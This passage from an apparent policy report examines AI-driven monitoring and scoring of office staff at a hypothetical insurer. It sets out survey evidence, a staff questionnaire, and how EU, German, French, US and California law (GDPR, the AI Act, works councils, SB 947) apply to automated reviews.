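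There is limited evidence on U.S. workers' formal rights to challenge the software. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, draws on a 2025 survey of union members. Of the 985 who remembered their last contract negotiation, 35% said the contract had some provision on automated management or surveillance. Only 17% reported a right to dispute a decision and 12% a right to correct data. These figures rest on members' recollections, some of which look doubtful. Members reported provisions most often in contracts from 2021 or earlier (52%) and much less often in those from 2022 (23%), although interest in the subject has surely grown since.

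### What protects office staff, and for how long

If doing difficult work isn't enough to protect employees from algorithmic management, bargaining power probably matters more. A data engineer with two other job offers can object to a monthly score more safely than a claims handler with none. When the OECD asked firms why they didn't use algorithmic management, cost was the most common reason in every country surveyed. Staff resistance came second everywhere except the United States, where a lack of skills was the second most common reason.

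National differences also suggest that technology alone doesn't determine how closely firms monitor their workers. Firms in all six countries can buy much the same software, yet 55% of US firms monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails, compared with 6% in the four EU countries. The OECD mentions regulation, attitudes and negotiation with staff as possible reasons for low adoption of such tools. In AIM-WORK, however, workplaces with a union had slightly more algorithmic management, even after allowing for industry and firm size. Unions may be better at shaping these systems than at keeping them out, or their members may just be more aware of them.

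Assistants weaken the protection workers had when their messages took a long time to read. Whether message monitoring in the EU stays as rare as it was in 2024 may therefore depend increasingly on rules and settings.

A weaker job market would make it harder for office workers to object to monitoring. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%, though in Denmark the effects on employment were below 1%. On online labour markets, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. An office translator who dislikes being monitored could once have threatened to go freelance, but that threat is less convincing now, and freelance platforms might monitor the translator more closely than the employer does.

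This puts the insurer's junior claims handlers in a weaker position than its experienced underwriters. To learn how the system affects people who can't easily leave, the firm should ask the juniors first.

### Pay, gender, disability and home working

Location tracking is more common in low-paid jobs, with a correlation of −0.14 between physical monitoring and income in AIM-WORK. Monitoring of computer activity is almost unrelated to income (0.03), though among self-employed people, higher earners report slightly more of it (0.13). Better-paid workers therefore don't seem to be less exposed to the kind of monitoring that happens in offices.

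People who work from home report slightly more monitoring of their computer activity (a correlation of 0.10). This could be because employers don't trust staff they can't see, or only because desk workers are more likely both to work from home and to use a computer their employer can monitor.

Men and women report about the same amount of algorithmic management in AIM-WORK, and Eurofound found little difference among online platform workers. Algorithmic management can still affect men and women differently, for example if a score leaves out training work that women do more of. Women may also lose more bargaining power, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put 8.5% of women's jobs in high-income countries in the group most exposed to AI, compared with 3.9% of men's.

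Age makes a clearer difference on platforms. Screen monitoring affected 38% of online platform workers aged 50 to 65 and 57% of those aged 18 to 34. Eurofound suggests that older workers use their experience and reputation to get better arrangements, which fits the idea that bargaining power matters. In the United States, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) writes that employers disproportionately use these technologies on workers of colour. In its survey, Black, Hispanic and younger union members were more likely to report contract terms covering the technologies.

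Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues' analysis of who experiences algorithmic management includes gender, age and nationality but not disability, which is a serious gap. Some of the risks to disabled workers are easy to foresee. An underwriter who dictates because of a hand injury produces few keystrokes, and a handler with a chronic illness may reply slowly on some days and quickly on others. Employers have to look for these cases themselves because the analysis doesn't cover them.

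### A questionnaire for staff

The insurer's works council could learn more from asking its own colleagues ten questions than from any of the national averages. Most of the questions need only a "yes", "no" or "don't know".

1. In the past month, how often have you felt stressed at work?
2. In the past six months, has anyone at work used software to find out how you work?
3. In the past six months, has software written anything about your work, such as a summary or a draft review?
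4. Does anyone expect you to reach a particular number, such as a score or a count of finished cases?
5. Has a score or text from software affected your pay, your promotion or the security of your job?
6. Could you explain to a new colleague how the software reached its latest result about you?
7. Have you ever asked anyone to correct such a result? If so, did they change it?
8. In the past month, have you put off useful work because it wouldn't count?
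9. Is the software's assessment of you fairer than your manager's own judgement, less fair or about the same?
10. Is it more useful to you than your manager's own feedback, less useful or about the same?

The question about stress comes first so that the others don't prompt people to think about monitoring before they answer it. Question 3 separates language models from older software, and questions 4 to 7 cover targets, consequences, opacity and appeal. Staff could add their type of job, gender, days worked from home and any disability or health condition that affects their work, but giving these details should be optional.

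At the insurer, the assistant writes a weekly summary about all 360 non-managers, so the correct answer to question 3 is "yes" for all of them. If only 200 answer "yes", the firm has failed to inform the other 160. The gap would also show roughly how much a survey of workers can underestimate this kind of monitoring.

To test the wording, the works council could ask a random half of staff about "software" in question 2 and the other half about "software, including AI". With 180 people in each half and about a quarter answering yes, a gap of less than about nine percentage points between the halves could easily be due to chance.

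The works council or an outside body should hold the answers and publish no results for groups smaller than ten, which rules out results for single teams. The answers must also stay out of any folder or mailbox that the assistant can search. Otherwise, a manager could ask it who complained.

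## Checking a deployment against European Union law

Most of the insurer's staff work in Germany, so its system has to comply with EU law as well as German law. Two EU laws apply directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, governs almost any use of information about identifiable people, including every record on the data map. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules according to how risky a use of AI is and classes the evaluation of workers as high-risk. For now the GDPR matters more, because lawmakers have postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

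The firm should have worked through the questions below before it switched on the three management functions. Courts haven't settled all of them, so some of the answers are only probable.

### Lawful basis

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. Staff consent is one such ground, but it counts only if people can freely refuse. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution asking for new legislation, calls free consent "highly unlikely" where one side clearly has more power. A claims handler who doesn't want the assistant to read her email, for example, would have to tell the manager who signs her review. Parliament would like to rule out consent as a ground for automated monitoring. The resolution isn't law, though, so consent can still work for something truly optional,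 such as volunteering for a two-week test.

The insurer's more realistic grounds are its employment contracts and its "legitimate interests". Both require the use of the data to be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work reasonably well. For legitimate interests, the firm must also show that the interests and rights of staff don't outweigh its own interest. It should do this separately for each function. An insurer clearly has an interest in knowing whether its handlers treat claims properly, but it will find it much harder to explain why this requires a weekly summary of everybody's chat messages.

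The GDPR requires a further justification, beyond legitimate interests, for processing special categories of data, which include health, religion and trade union membership. A handler's mailbox may well contain a note about a hospital appointment or a message to her union. A tool that reads all her email therefore creates a legal problem even if nobody at the firm wants to know about her health. Limiting the assistant's management functions to the claims system would remove most of this problem.

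### Purpose and proportionality

The GDPR also restricts secondary use of data, such as grading handlers on emails they wrote to settle claims. An employer can use data for a new purpose if it is compatible with the old one. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is and what the consequences could be. Handlers at the insurer can lose a bonus and, eventually, their job, which counts heavily against compatibility.

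The closest precedent on proportionality concerns an insurance company that wanted to record how many work steps each claims handler completed and compare the figures with those of colleagues to spot uneven workloads. A conciliation committee had approved the scheme, but Germany's Federal Labour Court struck it down in 2017. The court held that continuously recording and evaluating individual performance seriously interfered with the handlers' personality rights, and that the employer's interests did not justify this. The insurer's monthly score does much the same thing, and it also affects pay.

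But German courts sometimes allow continuous measurement. In 2023 the Hanover Administrative Court allowed Amazon to keep collecting minute-by-minute performance data at a warehouse in Winsen, overturning a ban by the regional data protection authority. The court accepted that Amazon needed the data to steer its logistics, plan training and give staff objective feedback. Live figures are easier to justify in a warehouse that moves workers between stations during a shift than in a claims department. The insurer would have to show a comparable need, and generally wanting to know who is productive probably wouldn't be enough.

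In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a Romanian company had dismissed an engineer after reading private messages he sent on a work account, some to his fiancée. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, found that the Romanian judges had not properly protected his privacy. They should have examined whether he knew about the monitoring in advance, how far it went, whether the employer had a good reason for it, whether a less intrusive method was available, and how serious the consequences were. These questions also work well as a checklist for an AI assistant.

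### Fines in offices and warehouses

Data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Actual fines for monitoring staff vary widely.

In 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million over a service centre in Nuremberg. Managers had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, partly from chats after sick leave or holidays. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, and the company used them, together with performance assessments, in decisions about people's jobs. The practice became known after a configuration error made the notes visible across the company for several hours. People wrote these notes themselves, but an assistant that summarises chats could produce similar ones without anyone intending it.

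CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023. It objected to three indicators. One flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and the other two recorded pauses of one to ten minutes and of more than ten minutes. CNIL thought staff might have to justify even very short breaks. It also criticised the company for keeping all the data for 31 days. France's highest administrative court reportedly reduced the fine to €15 million in December 2025, so anyone relying on the case will need the appeal ruling as well as CNIL's original decision.

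The best French example from an office is the €40,000 fine CNIL imposed on a property company in December 2024. The company's software took regular screenshots and counted employees as inactive when they hadn't touched the keyboard or mouse for between three and 15 minutes. The company could deduct that time from their pay. CNIL pointed out that the software treated meetings and phone calls as idle time, so it didn't measure working hours correctly. Validity therefore matters legally as well as practically, because it is hard to call a score necessary for managing work if it doesn't track good work.

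### Impact assessment

An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. European regulators list nine warning signs of high risk in their guidance, and they consider two usually enough to require an assessment. The insurer's deployment shows at least four: it scores people, monitors them systematically, combines records from several sources, and does this to employees, whom regulators regard as vulnerable because they can't easily object.

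The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The data map supplies most of the description, and the tests of summaries and scores provide evidence on the risks, including the share of flags that are likely to be wrong. The firm should ask staff or their representatives for their views where appropriate. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the firm must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

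An assessment of the original letter-writing tool wouldn't cover the Monday summaries, which carry different risks. An assessor should compare the date on the assessment with the date the firm switched on each function.

### When a signed review is still an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A low grade that costs someone a bonus, or leads towards dismissal, probably has such effects. The insurer would reply that its decisions aren't solely automated because a manager signs every review.

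The Court of Justice of the European Union weakened that reply in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court hearing the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the lender counted as making a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation of their score, because the lender usually can't give one and the scoring company wouldn't have to.

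By the same reasoning, the grade of 2 that the assistant proposes for the claims handler could itself count as the decision, even though her manager can change it. But SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, whereas the insurer controls both the proposed grade and the manager's approval, so a court might instead look at the whole process and ask whether the manager had a real part in it.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether humans had meaningfully reviewed Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber, which had the burden of proof, hadn't shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge. The insurer should therefore keep evidence that its managers reach their own view, since a policy that allows them to make changes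 proves very little.

If Article 22 applies, the insurer can make the decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the employee's explicit consent. None of these grounds fits well, because managers graded people legally before the insurer introduced the assistant. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The insurer lets staff attach a comment that nobody has to answer, which would not be enough.

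Article 22 also affects what the handler can find out. Anyone can ask for a copy of their personal data, and someone subject to an automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about its logic. In a 2025 case, an Austrian had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of a Dun & Bradstreet credit score. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to a court or authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The insurer's handlers could use this ruling to ask why they scored 61.

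The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, that may reduce these rights. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the changes would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, among others, have used access requests to gather evidence about how a company treated them.

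### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, decide on promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or traits. The insurer's system for drafting reviews clearly falls within this list.

A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished or prepares for an assessment. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated processing to evaluate somebody's performance at work. A tool that lists the handler's meetings may therefore stay outside the high-risk rules, but one that describes her as slow to reply probably won't, even if the vendor argues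 that its draft merely prepares the manager's assessment.

| Function | Is it a solely automated decision under the GDPR? | Is it high-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday summary | Not by itself, but it may feed one | Probably, if the text evaluates the person |
| Monthly score | Possibly, if managers rely on it strongly | Yes, if an AI system produces it |
| Drafted review with a grade | Possibly, if managers seldom form their own view | Yes |

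The condition in the second row matters because the AI Act doesn't cover all software. If people at the insurer wrote a fixed formula that adds up closed claims and reply times, the score may not count as AI. The handler would then have fewer rights because the scoring method was simpler. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, by the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), lists this among the gaps in EU law.

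The Act puts most duties on the provider, usually the vendor, which has to manage risks, document the system and test its accuracy. An employer that uses the system has fewer duties. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, mentions only informing workers beforehand and ensuring human oversight. The employer must inform both the affected workers and their representatives, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

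An employer can become a provider by accident. Suppose the vendor sold a general assistant for letters and documents, and the insurer's software team wrote the instructions that make it grade people. The insurer would then have given the system a high-risk purpose that the vendor didn't intend, and would take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a firm of 400 is likely to expect. An assessor should therefore find out who built the scoring function and what uses the vendor's terms allow.

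These high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer that buys a scoring tool in 2026 could therefore avoid the rules for some time, but vendors change these products often, so few exemptions should last long.

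The ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidance, it covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. Software that judges from a recording that a handler sounded irritated on the phone is therefore illegal. The ban probably doesn't cover software that infers her irritation from the words of her emails, though that software would still have to comply with the GDPR.

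### Works councils in Germany and France

German law gives the works council more control over the insurer's plans than either EU law gives an individual employee. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology designed to monitor staff. Courts apply this to any technology capable of monitoring them, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. If the insurer switched on its three functions without an agreement, the council could ask a labour court to stop it.

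The council also has a say over general criteria for appraising staff. It can consult experts at the employer's expense, and since 2021 this has been easier because the council no longer has to show that it needs an expert to assess the introduction of AI.

These rights depend on who can see the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employer had allowed them to use it in a browser through their own private accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they typed or use the tool to monitor them. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a company-wide assistant whose prompts and answers administrators can search, because the employer could use it for monitoring.

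However, a works council can't sign away employees' rights under the GDPR. In December 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in a case between an employee and a German company that had loaded staff data into the HR software Workday for testing, relying partly on a works agreement. The court held that such agreements must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that judges can review them in full. The Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee €200 because the company had transferred more of his data than the agreement allowed. The sum is small, but the insurer has 360 people in the same position as the claims handler.

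In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult their elected committee before they introduce new technology or staff monitoring. The committee can hire an expert, but its opinion doesn't bind the employer. Its power comes mostly from the employer having to wait for that opinion. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended several AI tools because the company had started a pilot before the committee had given its opinion. The company called the pilot an experiment, but the judge considered that the company had already begun using the tools. A French branch of the insurer would need to consult its committee before its first trial, even if the trial involved only 20 people.

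Elsewhere in the EU, a 2002 directive requires larger employers to inform and consult staff about decisions that could substantially change how work is organised. Its practical effect varies a lot with national law.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has written detailed rules on algorithmic management, but only for digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. On that day, the Commission was still urging them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively" (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

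The insurer's staff fall outside the directive because the insurer doesn't meet its definition of a platform. A platform organises work by individuals, at the request of a customer, through a website or an app that uses automated monitoring or decision-making. The insurer's customers buy insurance, not a claims handler's time. The table shows what difference this makes.

| Subject | Platform worker under the directive | The insurer's employee in Germany |
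|---|---|---|
| Forbidden data | Emotional state, private conversations, predictions of union activity | Depends mostly on the GDPR's general tests |
| Ending the working relationship | A person must decide | Solely automated decisions are barred, with exceptions |
| Reasons and review | Written reasons for serious decisions, and an answer to a request for review within two weeks | A right to contest if Article 22 applies; otherwise German dismissal law and the works council |
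| Checks on the system | An evaluation at least every two years, involving workers' representatives | Whatever the works agreement provides |
| Pressure | Systems must not put undue pressure on employed platform workers | General health and safety law |

A freelance developer who gets work through a platform may therefore have a clearer right to an answer than a developer employed by the insurer to do the same job. The employee usually has far better protection against dismissal in other respects and, in Germany, a works council. The difference in their right to an answer is harder to defend in EU countries with weaker works councils.

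### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission plans to deal with ordinary employers in a Quality Jobs Act. Commission vice-president Roxana Mînzatu had hoped to see the act adopted in early December 2026, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. The date then slipped. As of 7 December, the Commission was due to publish the act on 15 December, and trade unions were already demanding changes, according to *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) on the Slovak news site Teraz.sk.

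The text of the Quality Jobs Act's chapter on algorithmic management is not yet public. In July the Commission said it aimed to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) reported in August that it was still unclear whether the Commission would propose new measures in all five areas it had consulted on, which include algorithmic management, subcontracting and workplace safety.

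When the chapter appears, an assessor should first check which decisions it covers. The European Parliament wants rules for systems used "to take or to support decisions". The words "or to support" would cover a review that a model drafts and a manager signs, so the insurer could no longer argue about whether the manager's signature made the decision human. If the rules covered only fully automated decisions, the insurer could still argue about this under SCHUFA, as it can now.

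Even a strong proposal won't help the claims handler soon. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for writing it into national law came almost five years later. At the same pace, rules proposed in December 2026 would not apply to her until late 2031.

### What employers and unions want

BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers at EU level, opposes new legal requirements. It argues that they would delay the use of AI and widen Europe's productivity gap. It also rejects the Platform Work Directive as a model because lawmakers designed it for a very specific type of company. It lists ten EU laws that already govern AI at work and suggests a tool that gathers their requirements in one place. The German employers' association BDA (2026) also opposes new rules, which it says would fragment the law further.

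A single guide would be useful. The GDPR and the works council could probably already stop most of the insurer's system. But of BusinessEurope's ten laws, the Platform Work Directive doesn't help the insurer's staff, and several others don't deal with software at all.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) wants a separate directive on AI at work. It would require employers to disclose which AI systems they use and how they work, involve unions in decisions to introduce them, and let workers challenge and overturn the results. In its response to the July consultation, published by industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, the confederation warns that non-binding measures won't be enough. UNI Europa, which represents service workers, wants the platform rules to apply in all sectors, according to Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working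 life* (2026).

The unions' best argument concerns metric fixation. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, an employer can obey every data protection rule and still set an unreasonable target. The insurer could raise its target from 75 to 90 without using any new data, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a maximum. They want employers to assess the effects on health, equality and autonomy before introducing a system, and to suspend it if it does harm.

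The evidence on health is mixed. Finunions reports that a Eurofound analysis linked software monitoring of performance to poorer health and well-being, particularly in already demanding jobs. The AIM-WORK survey found no significant harm from the kind of monitoring typical of finance and insurance. Both compare workers at one point in time, so neither can show that monitoring caused any difference in health.

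The two sides are closer on this point than their statements suggest. EU safety law already obliges employers to assess all risks at work, and BusinessEurope supports clarifying that these include psychosocial risks, such as stress. The insurer can't assess those risks properly without looking at the score, the target and the threat of dismissal. If its safety assessment covers only chairs and screens, the works council can ask for a new one now.

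## Checking a deployment against United States and United Kingdom law

The insurer uses the same summaries, scores and drafted reviews in its smaller offices abroad. Suppose 30 of its people work in Sacramento, California, and 20 in London, and neither office has a works council. UK data protection law still closely resembles the EU's. US law starts from the opposite position and lets an employer monitor and grade its staff unless a particular law forbids it.

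### The American default and its federal limits

US employers can generally read what staff write on work accounts and devices, especially if they have told staff in a policy to expect it. Most can also dismiss people without giving a reason, so they can often lawfully fire somebody over a score that is wrong. Four older areas of federal law still apply to electronic monitoring and algorithmic management, so Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center exaggerates slightly when she says in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) that there are "literally no rules of the road" for them.

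| Area of federal law | What it covers now | Guidance that agencies have withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Communications privacy | Intercepting calls and messages, with wide exceptions for consent and for an employer's own systems | None specific to AI assistants |
| Discrimination | Decisions that disadvantage people because of race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its AI guidance in January 2025 |
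| Labour organising | Spying on or punishing staff who act together over pay or conditions | The labour board's general counsel rescinded a 2022 memo on electronic monitoring in February 2025 |
| Credit reporting | Reports on workers that an outside company compiles for employment decisions | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a 2024 circular on worker scores in May 2025 |

Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the law, but employers lose an official explanation of how the law applies to software, and the agencies will probably bring fewer cases. Employees can still sue under three of the four laws. Under the fourth, which covers labour organising, they have to complain to the National Labor Relations Board.

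Communications privacy law gives staff in the Sacramento office little protection from monitoring, because the firm runs the email system and staff accept monitoring when they sign its IT policy. Meeting transcripts need more care because California requires everyone on a confidential call, including the customer, to agree to a recording.

Discrimination law matters more. If a score counts speed, a handler who replies slowly because of a chronic illness may be entitled to an adjustment. A score that ignores training could also unintentionally disadvantage women. Lawyers call this "disparate impact", and in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop giving such cases priority. Staff would mostly have to bring these cases themselves, and would need figures for the whole office that only the employer has.

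US labour law protects most private-sector employees below supervisor level when they act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Two handlers who compare their scores and complain together about the target therefore have some protection. A manager who asks the assistant which handlers have been in touch with a union organiser is probably breaking the law. The 2022 memo proposed a broader rule, which would have presumed a violation whenever an employer's monitoring as a whole tended to discourage such activity, but the labour board never adopted it.

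Credit-reporting law probably doesn't apply if the vendor only runs software on the insurer's own records. If the vendor sells a score that draws on data from other employers, the insurer may need each person's permission and may have to show them the report before acting on it. In January 2026 job applicants sued the hiring-software company Eightfold on a similar theory, so the courts may clarify what this law covers.

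### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California has gone further than the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), California is the only US state that bans employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. An assessor should read the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), because some summaries still describe earlier drafts.

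The Act covers software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. The insurer's monthly score and proposed grades fit this description. Even a fixed formula might count as data analytics, although it could fall outside the EU's AI Act. A Monday summary in ordinary prose is less clearly covered.

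For discipline and dismissal, the Act sets these rules:

1. The employer can't rely solely on the system.
2. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as work product, peer reviews, personnel files or managers' evaluations.
3. If the person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for that decision.
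4. When the employer announces a decision that relied primarily on the system, it must send a separate notice in plain language. The notice must admit the reliance, confirm that a person corroborated the output, give a human contact, explain the right to a description of the data and state that retaliation is illegal.
5. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

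The word "incomplete" would help someone in the claims handler's position. If a reviewer knows that she spent 30% of her time on training, and concludes that her score is incomplete because it leaves out that time, the reviewer can't use the score to discipline her.

But the corroboration rule is weaker than it appears. The reviewer can use the same data that produced the output, and so could confirm that the employee closed 70 claims without learning why. Managers' evaluations also count as corroboration, and at the insurer the assistant drafts those, so an evaluation it drafted could corroborate a score it produced. The June version of the bill would have required an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), but the final text requires only corroboration. CDF Labor Law, a firm that represents employers,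 tells clients in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that the reviewer will need to look at evaluations, files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. This is good advice, but the Act lists these sources only as examples.

Lawmakers also cut back access to data. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that employees would originally have received a copy of the last 12 months of data behind the decision. A description of the data might list "closed claims and reply times" without letting a handler check either figure. California's general privacy law lets employees of larger businesses ask for a copy of their personal information, which may be a better way to get the data.

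Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act, because lawmakers removed workers' own right to sue. The penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can also award punitive damages. The burden of proof strongly favours employees. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The wording, apparently left over from an earlier draft, mentions "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions but not dismissals, and an employer might try to exploit the gap.

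The June version also covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts. Uber and Lyft had opposed the bill. The final Act covers only employees, so it does not protect ride-hailing drivers who work as contractors. In the EU, by contrast, platform workers have more detailed rights than other workers.

### The 2025 veto and employers' objections

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. In his veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected that the bill required notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also argued that banning customer ratings as the main input to a system would remove a useful way of rewarding good employees, and he wanted to see how the state's new privacy rules worked before adding another law. SB 7 was also wider in scope, covering hiring and promotion, as HR Dive reported.

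SB 947 left out the notice before use and the limit on customer ratings. Nobody has yet been able to assess the privacy rules, because employers don't have to comply with the relevant part until January 2027.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 947 would impose heavy compliance costs, expose even the smallest employers to expensive litigation and discourage tools that could reduce bias. The coalition was criticising a broader version than the one Newsom signed. The compliance burden looks small for an employer like the insurer. If the Sacramento office issues four warnings a year and spends 100 minutes checking each review, the checks take less than seven hours a year.

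*SB 947 (McNerney) Employment* (2026) makes more specific objections on behalf of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday. It objects that the bill doesn't define when reliance becomes "primary", and that one dismissal could fall under several sets of California rules with different tests of human involvement. The first objection is right, and the vagueness hurts employees as well as employers. The second is also fair, but an employer could avoid much of the confusion by applying the strictest test of human review to every serious decision.

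The labour coalition supporting the bill cited a Resume Builder survey in which a fifth of managers who used AI for critical decisions let it decide without human input. This appears to be the vendor survey with the doubtful sample, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### When a drafted review leads to a warning

Suppose the assistant proposes a grade of 1 for a handler in Sacramento, the manager signs the review, and HR sends a formal warning. The Act doesn't define "disciplinary", but a formal warning very probably qualifies. A grade of 1 without a warning is harder to classify, but it is the first of the insurer's two steps towards dismissal, so the firm would be wise to treat it as disciplinary.

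Whether the firm relied primarily on the draft depends on what the manager did. These answers are only probable because no court has applied the Act yet.

| What the manager did | Did the firm rely primarily on the system? |
|---|---|
| Signed the draft after five minutes without opening a source | Yes, and arguably it relied solely on the system |
| Checked a few sources and kept the proposed grade | Probably, since the draft supplied the grade and the reasons |
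| Wrote down a grade of 1, with reasons, before opening the draft | Probably not, unless the reasons came from the monthly score |
| Investigated a serious customer complaint and based the warning on that | No |

Because the burden of proof can fall on the firm, it needs a dated record of the manager's own grade. A manager may sincerely say months later that they would have chosen a 1 anyway, but anchoring makes that statement weak evidence.

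An employer that relies primarily on software has to give the employee written notice of this. Few will want to, and many will probably say instead that the manager made the decision with some help from a draft. The Act will have worked well, even with few notices, if managers really start forming their own view first, but it will have changed very little if employers only reword their forms. The Labor Commissioner would have to examine individual cases to tell which had happened.

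### Pay, promotion and California's other rules

SB 947 doesn't cover pay or promotion. If the claims handler worked in Sacramento, the Act wouldn't cover her proposed grade of 2 if its only effect was to reduce her bonus. A broader bill, AB 1018, would have covered evaluations, pay and promotion, but it hadn't passed by 1 September, the day after the deadline (GovBuddy, *AB 1018*, 2026).

California's privacy rules on automated decisions cover pay, promotion and the assignment of work. They apply to larger businesses, including those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, so a 400-person insurer probably has to comply from 1 January 2027. But they apply only when technology fully or substantially replaces a human decision. According to the Business Software Alliance, a decision counts as human if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant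 information, and has the authority to change the result. This is close to meaningful human review, although it doesn't mention time for the review.

A manager who signs 12 drafts at five minutes each hasn't analysed any other information, so the rules would apply to those bonuses. The firm would have to explain the system before using it and, in general, let staff either opt out or appeal to a person who can change the decision. A further exception covers tools that an employer uses only to allocate work or pay, provided they work as intended and don't discriminate. If the manager opens the sources and thinks about them, the rules don't apply at all. The privacy agency had considered covering software that was a "key factor" in a human decision, which would have included most drafted reviews. It chose the narrower test even though some commenters warned that employers would keep a person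 in the process only in name.

Civil rights rules in force since October 2025 apply even when software only helps a person decide. They prohibit discrimination and require employers to keep the system's data for four years. Bias tests can serve as evidence in a discrimination case, so the insurer has a legal reason to run them and keep the results.

| Decision in Sacramento | No Robo Bosses Act | Privacy rules | Civil rights rules |
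|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Yes, if the firm relies solely or primarily on the system | Yes, if no person is really involved | Yes, if it discriminates |
| Formal warning | Same as for dismissal | Probably not | Yes, if it discriminates |
| Smaller bonus | No | Yes, if no person is really involved | Yes, if it discriminates |
| Refused promotion | No | Yes, if no person is really involved | Yes, if it discriminates |

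None of the three therefore covers a bonus that a manager sets after reading a draft that is biased but not discriminatory, such as one that undervalues training. The claims handler faces this problem, which is probably far more common than dismissal by software.

### Inferring emotions and collecting neural data

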